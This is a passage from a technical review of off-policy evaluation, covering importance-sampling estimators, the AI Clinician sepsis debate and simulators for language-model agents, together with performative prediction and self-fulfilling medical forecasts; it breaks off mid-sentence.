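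Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a log stops applying after a switch between models. Some systems switch between a cheap and an expensive language model in the middle of a task, and researchers often evaluate them by splicing together recorded outputs. Gonuguntla tried real switches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. One model worked on a bug, and the other took over 30% or 70% of the way through the run, in an exact reconstruction of the environment. After an early switch, the new run matched only the first 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps before it departed from the log. Restarting the same model from the same point matched the first 27% of the steps for one model and 74% for the other, so randomness explains only part of the mismatch.

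Predictions from the logs also did badly. They missed all three successes that followed a switch and included two that never happened. Five cases are very few, and these small models solved at most 3% of the bugs when working alone. Still, always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

### Reweighting the log

Statisticians have a correction for this, called importance sampling. Write $\pi_b$ for the policy that produced the log, $\pi_e$ for the new policy, and $R(\tau)$ for the total reward of a run. The value of the new policy is

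$$J(\pi_e)=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_e}(\tau)R(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{p_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,R(\tau).$$

The second sum is an average over runs of the *old* policy, in which each run counts in proportion to how much likelier the new policy would have made it. Splitting both probabilities into policy and environment factors gives

$$w(\tau)=\frac{p(o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_e(a_t\mid h_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}{p(o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_b(a_t\mid h_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\pi_e(a_t\mid h_t)\,\big/\,\pi_b(a_t\mid h_t).$$

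The environment factors cancel. Nobody needs to know how a patient's body or a web shop responds to an action, only how likely each policy was to take it. With $N$ logged runs, the estimate is

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(\tau_i)R(\tau_i).$$

It is right on average if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, and if the recorded history contains everything that influenced both the old policy's choices and the outcome.

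Being right on average is little comfort if the estimate varies wildly from one log to the next. Suppose the old agent chose between two actions, A and B, with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses A 90% of the time. Each A in the log then multiplies a run's weight by $0.9/0.5=1.8$ and each B by $0.1/0.5=0.2$. The mean weight is 1, as it should be, but the mean squared weight is $0.5\times1.8^2+0.5\times0.2^2=1.64$ per step, and over $T$ steps it is $1.64^T$. Dividing the number of runs by this figure gives the *effective sample size*, which is roughly the number of the new agent's own runs that would be equally informative. For a log of 100,000 runs:

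| Steps per run | Mean squared weight | Effective runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 61,000 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 8,400 |
| 10 | 141 | 710 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 5 |

In runs of twenty steps, the new agent would choose A at least 18 times in 68% of its runs. The old agent did so in about 20 of its 100,000 runs, and those 20 carry about two thirds of the expected weight. A run in which every choice was A would have a weight of 127,000, more than the expected total for the whole log. The new agent would produce such a run 12% of the time, but there is a 91% chance that the log contains none.

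The loss depends heavily on how much the policies differ. If the new agent chose A only 60% of the time, the mean squared weight would be 1.04 per step, and about 46,000 effective runs would still remain after twenty steps.

### Other estimators

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$:

$$\hat J_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w(\tau_i)R(\tau_i)}{\sum_i w(\tau_i)} .$$

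The estimate always falls within the range of rewards in the log, but it is biased, and the bias shrinks as the log grows. If one run has almost all the weight, the estimate is close to that run's reward.

A *per-decision* version multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the step when that reward arrives. This helps if there are rewards along the way, but not if the only reward is survival at the end.

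*Fitted-Q evaluation* does without the weights. It fits a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the new policy from then on. Starting from a guess, it repeatedly adjusts $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards

$$r_t+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s_{t+1})\,Q(s_{t+1},a'),$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later rewards. The new policy's value is its average $Q$ in the starting states. No product of ratios appears, so the variance doesn't explode with the length of the run. However, the method assumes that the state $s$ summarises the history adequately and that the fitted function is accurate even for actions the old policy rarely took. An error there enters the targets for earlier steps and spreads.

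*Doubly robust* estimators combine the two ideas. For a single decision the formula is

$$\hat V(s)+\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\left(r-\hat Q(s,a)\right),$$

where $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the new policy's actions. If $\hat Q$ is correct, the second term averages zero. If $\hat Q$ is wrong but the action probabilities are correct, the second term cancels the error on average. One correct ingredient is enough. But over many steps the ratios multiply again, and with a poor $\hat Q$ the estimate can be as erratic as plain importance sampling.

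*State-density* estimators avoid the product by weighting single steps instead of whole runs, using

$$\frac{d_{\pi_e}(s)}{d_{\pi_b}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)},$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. If choosing A or B made no difference to the state, the first factor would be 1 and the mean squared weight would stay at 1.64 however long the run. The method therefore suits problems in which a modest number of states keep recurring. An evaluator has to estimate the first factor from the log, and for a language-model agent, which reads its whole history, the state *is* the history. The ratio of densities is then the product of all the earlier action ratios, and nothing has been gained.

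### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, and the doses they give vary greatly. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) derived a treatment policy from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and used 48 variables to sort patients into 750 states. Combining five dose levels for each treatment gave 25 possible actions. They counted how often each action had led from one state to another, assigned a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and computed the action with the highest expected reward in each state.

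The team compared this policy with the doctors' using weighted importance sampling. If a policy recommends exactly one action per state, this method gives zero weight to every patient whose doctors departed from it even once. The team therefore assumed that the policy would take its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the 24 others 1% of the time. This kept all the patients in the calculation, though some had very little weight. If the 1% is spread evenly, a single disagreement reduces a patient's weight about 2,400-fold.

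On 79,073 admissions from a second database, the AI policy had an estimated value of 84.5 and the doctors' policy 56.9. With these rewards, 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of roughly 8% at most, in a database where 16.4% of the patients died in hospital. An improvement that large would be very surprising because, according to the paper, every new treatment of the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce mortality. As further evidence, the paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses came closest to those the AI policy recommended.

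Both kinds of evidence were already in doubt. Months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had applied the same methods to sepsis patients from the Boston database. Three of the AI Clinician's developers (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal) co-wrote that paper. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received the treatment that a learned policy recommended at every step of their stay. Those stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

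The unweighted estimators returned values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The weighted per-decision estimator gave more plausible values, but ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. A weighted doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy, but it relied on a model whose predictions were too good to be possible even if no patients died.

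Gottesman and colleagues also plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. As in the AI Clinician paper, mortality was lowest where the gap was smallest. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the learned policy with random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses doctors gave. Almost any policy therefore seems to do best where doctors gave doses close to its recommendations.

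Hidden confounders are a separate problem that a larger log would not solve. A confounder is anything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 50 of them look worse at the bedside. Doctors give a drug to 40 of those 50 and to 10 of the others. The drug cuts the risk of death from 50% to 40% in the patients who look worse and from 10% to 8% in the rest. About 17 of the 50 treated patients die, but only 9 of the 50 untreated ones, so the drug seems to nearly double the death rate. Importance sampling does not remove this bias. Doctors treat half of the patients with this record, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimated death rate without the drug is 18%. If none of the patients got the drug, the true rate would be 30%.

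No statistical test can establish that the records contain every confounder, but researchers can estimate how much the result depends on that assumption. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calculates how low a policy's value could be if the true chances of moving between states differed from the logged ones by up to a chosen factor. In a sepsis simulator, one estimate fell from 0.53 with no deviation to 0.34 with a factor of four.

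Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models the AI Clinician's team had built. They also argued that importance sampling largely left the hard cases out of the AI's score. A patient who dies despite standard treatment counts against the doctors, but has almost no weight in the score of a policy that would have chosen a different treatment.

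Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug estimate discards everyone who received a drug and so covers only the healthiest patients. They argued that this does not explain the AI policy's score, because that policy recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. They added that the policy avoids unusual treatments, since in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action.

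That is a fair answer to the suspicion that the AI had merely learned to withhold treatment, but it doesn't show that the patients with most of the weight in the estimate are typical. Even if doctors agreed with the policy half the time at each step, they would agree throughout a 13-step stay in only about one in 8,000 cases. According to the reply, the team's model also predicted a mortality of 22.47% when it simulated the doctors' policy, compared with an actual 22.5%. But this tests the model only on the one policy with plentiful data.

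Jeter and colleagues had a weaker case when they tried to reproduce the AI Clinician. They trained their own model on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and showed that it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of low blood pressure. As Komorowski and colleagues objected in their reply, one patient's result from a different model tells us little about the original. The two sides hardly differed on the practical question, since Komorowski and colleagues also called off-policy evaluation "a very difficult problem" and described the system as nowhere near ready for use on patients.

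Later papers differ in how they treat off-policy estimates. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) omits them for its own sepsis policy, partly because a policy of never treating critical patients could score very well. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, stresses that researchers must first estimate the doctors' action probabilities, and that the result depends critically on how well they do it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) still reports an estimated policy value, but also measures how often intensive-care physicians chose the treatment that experts had rated best.

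### Language-model agents

With software agents, a log can hold everything the old agent read, which removes the hidden confounders, and anyone with access to the old model can compute how likely it was to write each action. However, the runs are long and the actions are free text. Gonuguntla notes that an old model gives a probability near zero to most of what a new one would write.

Large differences can also build up from steps that each look ordinary. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the individual actions of an agent trained by reinforcement learning remained plausible under the model that training started from. But if the two models' probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.65 per step, always in the same direction, they differ over 50 steps by a factor of about 75 billion.

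Liu and colleagues measured such differences in four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several articles) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments in a text-based world). When half of the new agent's actions were random, the natural logarithm of a run's weight, measured in *nats*, reached 28 in WebShop, 35 in ALFWorld, 24 in HotpotQA and 18 in ScienceWorld. A difference of 35 nats is a factor of $e^{35}$, or about $1.6\times10^{15}$, and it occurred in both directions.

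Their alternative is to learn a simulator of the environment and run the new agent inside it:

1. Train a model on between 256 and 744 logged runs to predict the next observation, as a list of numbers, from the history and the latest action. Train it also to predict the reward and whether the run has ended.
2. Give the new agent a starting observation from the log and let it choose an action.
3. Generate the next observation by *diffusion*, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps. Let the agent choose again, and continue until the predicted end.
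4. Average the predicted scores over 32 or 64 such runs.

To test this, Liu and colleagues made five versions of each new agent, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the actions were random. They ran all the versions in the real environment and compared their ranking by true success rate with their ranking by estimated success rate. They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

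| Comparison | Learned simulator | Weighted importance sampling | Fitted Q | Doubly robust | Plain importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one agent | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.82 | 0.97 | −0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.21 | −0.82 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.70 |
| WebShop | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.90 |
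| HotpotQA, two agents | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.64 | −0.52 |
| **Mean** | **0.82** | **0.48** | **0.10** | **−0.15** | **−0.61** |

The evidence that the classical estimators failed is convincing. Some doubly robust estimates reached $6\times10^{20}$ for a score that lies between 0 and 1. Weighted importance sampling came second, but Liu and colleagues attribute its high correlations to ties that arose when the computer rounded tiny weights to zero. Fitted-Q evaluation was not tested fairly. The language model doesn't provide a probability for every possible action, so the team had to assume that the agent always took the action with the highest $Q$.

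The simulator's success is less convincing. Without seeing the log, anyone could have guessed that more random actions lead to fewer successes. In the five single-agent comparisons, that guess has a rank correlation with the true success rates of between 0.90 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.95. The simulator's mean is 0.82, and it beats the guess in none of the five. Only the comparison of two HotpotQA agents, with ten versions in all, required more than this guess, and there the simulator's 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 1.00. The other comparisons have only five points each, so their intervals are wider. For the first ALFWorld agent, the interval runs from −0.91 to 1.00.

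The estimated success rates themselves were far from the real ones. The second ALFWorld agent succeeded in 25% of its real runs without random actions and in none when all its actions were random. The simulator's estimates were 79% and 78%. One reason may be that the team repeated every successful run five times in the training data.

The derivation also contains an error. To steer the simulated runs towards the new agent's behaviour, the method multiplies the probability of each logged run by the new agent's action probabilities, but doesn't divide by the old agent's, which the paper treats as unknown. This doesn't generally recover the new agent's distribution, although the paper says it can do so exactly. If the old agent chose A 90% of the time and the new one chooses A and B equally often, the products are $0.9\times0.5$ and $0.1\times0.5$, which rescale to the *old* agent's 90/10 split.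 The new agent still picks its own actions in the simulator, so the error affects the observations. The simulator favours situations in which the new agent would probably do what the logged agents did, a bias that a real web shop doesn't have. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli et al., 2025), an earlier diffusion method for continuous control tasks, does subtract the old policy's contribution.

Other simulators generate the next observation as text. *From Word to World* (2026) trained language models to do this in five environments and found that the benefits depended on how much behaviour the training data covered and how complex the environment was. The Decoder reports that agreement between simulated and real success rose to nearly 100% when the researchers started the simulations from real observations.

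Companies already simulate part of a new model's deployment before releasing it. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations. In a test on GPT-5.4, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method works well for a single reply because the new model responds to a real conversation history. But the old model's earlier replies shaped that history, and the new model's replies might have led to a different conversation. For agents with tools, OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses.

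The bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that this caught failed tool calls before they reached real customers. In these tests, tools that would change an account return made-up responses, so side effects and lasting changes remain untested. *CARE* (2026) also uses a simulator for customer service, and notes that nobody has yet measured how closely the simulator resembles real use.

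*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats each turn of a conversation as a separate decision, caps the weights at 50 and makes no claim about the value of a policy over a whole conversation. This keeps the variance low but leaves out how one turn affects the next.

### Calibration, fairness and refusal rates from a log

These difficulties affect every other measure computed from a log. Suppose an old agent chooses evenly between two search tools, and its runs succeed 90% of the time with the first and 50% with the second. It always states a confidence of 70%, which matches its overall success rate, so it is perfectly calibrated on its own log. A new agent that also always states 70% but uses the second tool 90% of the time will succeed in only 54% of its runs. Weighting the old runs by 0.2 for the first tool and 1.8 for the second recovers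 the 54%, because the agents differ in only one choice. With twenty such choices, 100,000 logged runs are again equivalent to about five, too few to fill even one of the bins used to compute calibration error.

Sometimes the old records contain no relevant cases to reweight. A lender has no repayment data for people it rejected, so its log can't be used to measure how fairly a new policy would treat the creditworthy ones among them. Similarly, if an agent declined every suspicious request at the first message, its records don't include the later steps at which a more willing successor would have to stop.

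A calibration error, approval gap or refusal rate computed from a log therefore describes the policy that produced the log. An evaluator who applies it to a new agent should report the effective number of runs that remain after reweighting. If only a few remain, the evaluator has to run the new agent, in a sandbox or on a small scale.

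## Calibration when acting on a forecast changes the outcome: a cancer prognosis

An evaluator who runs a new system gets records of the policy being evaluated, but the system's forecasts may then change the outcomes they predict. If doctors use a survival forecast to choose treatments, the forecast helps determine who survives. This can happen even with one forecast and one decision per patient.

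*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those who will probably live longest. Researchers train a model on the hospital's records to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get low forecasts, and the doctors stop treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped and now gives it only to patients who don't benefit.

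### Better scores and more deaths

The paper gives no survival rates for this example, so these numbers are invented. Of patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive either way. There are 100 patients of each kind, and doctors treat anyone whose forecast is above 50%.

| | Before deployment | After deployment | After recalibration |
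|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Survivors, fast-growing | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Survivors, slow-growing | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Twenty more patients die, yet discrimination improves, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. The Brier score also improves, even before anyone corrects the model. Outcomes are easier to predict in a group with 20% survival than in one with 40%, and that gain outweighs the penalty for the wrong forecast.

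The calibration error is the only warning sign. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data, which lowers the survival forecast for fast-growing tumours to 20%. Doctors still withhold the treatment and 20% of these patients survive, so the forecast is now correct.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and *harmful* if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model is always self-fulfilling if treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, regardless of how well the model discriminated before deployment. In their simulations, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC without extreme treatment effects.

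A useful model can look worse after deployment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of a high-risk group and 10% of an equally large low-risk group have heart attacks. Doctors start giving a preventive drug to the high-risk group, and that group's heart attack rate falls to 15%. The model's AUROC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the drug works. A hospital that monitored only AUROC might withdraw the model.

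In this simple setting only one group's treatment changes, so the change in AUROC shows whether the model did harm, if we also know how doctors treated patients before.

| Forecast and treatment rule | Earlier practice | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival; treat those with good prospects | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Survival; treat those with good prospects | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
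| Heart attack; treat those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Heart attack; treat those at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this as a way to look for past harm but don't recommend it as a test for new models. It assumes two groups, a treatment threshold and an unchanged mix of patients.

The radiotherapy hospital is hypothetical, but doctors do use forecasts this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from overtreatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical rule for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, and stem-cell transplant recipients fall below that threshold, their survival may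 fall further. Later improvements in ECMO might help them, but the hospital's records would not show it.

### Calibration before and after deployment

In the radiotherapy example, the model was calibrated on the old data and then stopped being calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this has to happen whenever acting on the model changes survival in either group. Their theorem has these conditions:

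- The model uses one feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth.
- Earlier doctors treated everyone or no one, while the new rule treats only the group with the higher forecast.
- The mix of patients stays the same.
- The model is calibrated on the old data.

The model then stays calibrated after deployment if and only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

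The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues is short. For a group $x$, let $\pi_0(x)$ be 1 if doctors treated it before deployment and 0 if they didn't, and let $\pi_f(x)$ be the same for the period after. Let $s_1(x)$ and $s_0(x)$ be the survival rates with and without treatment. The survival rate in the group changes by

$$\mu_f(x)-\mu_0(x)=\bigl(\pi_f(x)-\pi_0(x)\bigr)\bigl(s_1(x)-s_0(x)\bigr).$$

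Under the new rule, one group gets treatment and the other does not, so the two groups must have different forecasts. Each forecast therefore applies to a single group, and calibration requires it to equal that group's survival rate. It can equal the rate both before and after deployment only if the rate stays the same, which requires one of the two factors to be zero. For fast-growing tumours the product is $(0-1)(0.4-0.2)=-0.2$, so the forecast is off by 0.2.

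With more features, several kinds of patient may share a forecast. If a change in treatment raised the survival rate of some by ten percentage points and lowered it by ten for an equal number, the forecast would remain calibrated. But if the same model is calibrated in both periods and the mix of patients is the same, the overall survival rate cannot have changed, because a calibrated model's average forecast equals that rate.

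A model calibrated both before and after deployment can still be useful for treatment decisions, contrary to the paper's conclusion, because survival is not the only thing that matters to patients. If the hospital had stopped treating the patients with *slow-growing* tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 40% and 70%, the model would have stayed calibrated, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

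A model that is calibrated in two successive periods may still have done harm earlier. The recalibrated forecast of 20% matches both its training data and all later data because doctors had stopped treating these patients before the hospital collected any of that data.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of forecasts that change what they forecast. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of features and outcomes $Z$ that arises when people act on that model. With a loss $\ell$, the *performative risk* is

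$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The model appears twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution, just as the policy did in the error of an agent that learns by imitation. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ only has to be the best one for the data that it brings about itself:

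$$\theta_{\text{PS}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Retraining a stable model on the data it produced returns the same model. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes optimality, by contrast, as counterfactual, because it compares a model with others on the data those others would have produced.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. A feature $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the model forecasts $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the outcome has probability $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, so a bolder forecast makes itself more likely to come true. Retraining replaces $\theta$ with $\mu+\varepsilon\theta$. Under squared loss the stable and optimal values are

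$$\theta_{\text{PS}}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \theta_{\text{PO}}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Take $\mu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$. Starting from zero, retraining gives 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and so on, approaching 0.143. When $X=1$, the stable model forecasts 64.3%, which matches how often the event happens. The optimal model forecasts 75%, but the event then happens only 67.5% of the time. The optimal model is overconfident, yet it has the better Brier score, 0.225 against 0.230. Forecasting the true probability is sure to give the best expected Brier score only if that probability stays fixed when the forecast changes. Here a forecaster can improve the score by exaggerating, because this makes the outcome more predictable.

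Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions:

- Changing the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon d$. The measure here is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is smooth: its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the change in the parameters or the data.
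- The loss is strongly convex: it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, with $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$.

If two models differ by $d$, the data they lead to differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, which shifts the gradient by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. The curvature of the loss then keeps the two retrained models within $\varepsilon\beta d/\gamma$ of each other. When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining brings them closer together. Perdomo and colleagues also give examples showing that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions on the loss or on the size of $\varepsilon$ is not met.

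Thresholds violate the first condition, because a tiny change in the forecast can switch a patient's treatment. Suppose doctors prescribe the heart drug whenever the forecast risk is above 20%. A model trained on untreated patients forecasts 30%, so doctors prescribe the drug and the risk falls to 15%. The retrained model forecasts 15%, so doctors stop prescribing and the risk returns to 30%. Further retraining repeats this cycle indefinitely. Any fixed forecast for this group is wrong, just as an agent's low confidence can be wrong about the final result if it prompts the agent to ask for help.

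### Why a stable forecast may be a bad one

When people respond only weakly to forecasts, stability is a reasonable goal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, if the loss also changes by at most $L$ times any change in the data, every stable model lies within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one. When people respond more strongly, stability may not help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining still converges when $\varepsilon$ is between half of $\gamma/\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, but to the model with the *highest* performative risk.

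The problem is more fundamental in the radiotherapy example because the harmful forecast of 20% is both stable and optimal. For patients with fast-growing tumours, any forecast up to 50% leads to 20% survival, and the best possible Brier score is 0.16. Any forecast above 50% leads to treatment and 40% survival, but its Brier score is worse than 0.25, so withholding treatment is the better policy if judged by accuracy alone.

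If doctors treated patients only when their forecast chance of survival was above 30%, forecasts of 40% and 20% would both prove accurate. A model trained on treated patients would keep forecasting 40% and one trained on untreated patients would keep forecasting 20%, so the survival of future patients would depend on which records the researchers started with. The Brier score would favour the 20% forecast, even though fewer patients would survive under it.

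Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, describe this as a tension between *forecasting* outcomes and *steering* them. Squared error rewards forecasting, whereas a loss that counts deaths rewards steering. With the original threshold of 50%, a false forecast of, say, 60% for fast-growing tumours would reduce the second loss because it gets the patients treated. It would be better to change the treatment rule than to exaggerate the forecast.

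*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, notes that people often make medical forecasts to prevent the predicted outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the distributions they induce. That aim leads to good treatment only if "work well" includes the patients' outcomes. Similarly, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo show in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) that a group-fairness trade-off measured before deployment may disappear afterwards.

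### Can a forecaster always be calibrated?

Economists studied this problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because the public's reaction can make them wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that forecasts which influence events can still be calibrated. They did not show how to find such forecasts efficiently.

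*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a method that works even when people react abruptly to forecasts, as doctors with a threshold do. The forecaster publishes one forecast at a time, observes the outcome and updates its forecasting rule with an algorithm designed to stay calibrated against an adversary. After $n$ rounds, the final forecaster picks one of the $n$ earlier rules at random for each new case. Its calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, both overall and within each group in a chosen collection. Calibration that holds across such a collection of groups is called *multicalibration*.

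The random choice solves the heart-drug problem only in a formal sense. If a random third of the patients get a forecast of 20% and the rest get 20.1%, the first group goes untreated and 30% of them have heart attacks, while the others get the drug and 15% do. The overall rate is 20%, almost exactly the average forecast. An ordinary calibration plot would put both forecasts in one bin and show no error, although chance now determines who gets the drug.

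Perdomo proves that forecasts of this kind are stable but can also be as inaccurate as possible. In his example, an event has probability $p+0.01$ if the forecast $p$ is at most 0.5, and $p-0.01$ if $p$ is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every calibration test that varies continuously with the forecast. Its squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecaster could have here. Always forecasting 0, or always 1, would reduce the error to 0.01.

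### Forecasting the effect of an action

A forecast of 20% for fast-growing tumours is accurate for untreated patients, but to decide whether to give radiotherapy, doctors need to know how many patients would survive with it. The original forecast of 40% was correct for that. The hospital wrongly took a low chance of survival with radiotherapy as evidence that radiotherapy was not worth giving. If the researchers had labelled the forecast "40% if treated", it would have stayed true whatever the doctors did, though there would soon have been no treated patients left to check it against.

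Kim and Perdomo make the decision an input to the forecast. They assume *outcome performativity*, which means that a decision $a$ about a person with features $x$ affects the outcome but not the features, so the outcome has a fixed probability $p^*(x,a)$. For example, a school's forecast that a pupil may drop out can change whether the pupil graduates, but not the pupil's earlier test scores. The assumption fails if people alter their features to get a better forecast, as loan applicants may. It also fails during a course of treatment when today's dose changes tomorrow's blood pressure.

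Under this assumption a form of calibration survives. Let $\tilde p(x,a)$ be the model's forecast for each combination of person and action. For every decision rule $h$ and loss $\ell$ in chosen sets, the expected loss has to be almost the same whether outcomes come from reality or from the model:

$$\Bigl|\ \mathbb E_{y\sim p^*(x,h(x))}\,\ell(x,h(x),y)\;-\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\tilde p(x,h(x))}\,\ell(x,h(x),y)\ \Bigr|\le\varepsilon .$$

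Kim and Perdomo call this *performative outcome indistinguishability*, and they also require it for the rules that the model recommends. The recommended rule's loss is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the loss of the best rule in the set. By definition, the recommended rule has the lowest loss under the model's predictions, and for each of these two rules the predicted loss differs from the real loss by at most $\varepsilon$.

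Hospitals with different goals can use a model that meets this requirement without retraining it. Here the model forecasts 40% survival with treatment and 20% without it for fast-growing tumours, and 70% either way for slow-growing ones. A hospital that wants to save lives and avoid pointless side effects would treat only the fast-growing group. One that considered the side effects as bad as a 30-point drop in survival would treat nobody, because treatment raises survival by at most 20 points.

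But the guarantee covers only the chosen rules and losses. Suppose the only rules are to treat everyone or no one, and the only loss is the number of deaths. A model that forecasts 55% survival with treatment and 45% without for every patient passes perfectly, since those are the averages over both groups. Its forecasts correctly favor treating everyone over treating no one, but they cannot show that half the patients gain nothing from treatment.

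### Why this takes an experiment or causal assumptions

After deployment, the hospital's records show 20% survival among untreated patients with fast-growing tumours and 70% among treated patients with slow-growing ones. These records would be the same whether radiotherapy raised survival in the fast-growing group to 40%, left it at 20% or lowered it to 10%, so no calibration test on them can distinguish the three cases, however many patients they cover.

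Kim and Perdomo therefore learn their model from a randomised trial. If a coin toss decides each patient's treatment, the expected loss of any rule $h$ is

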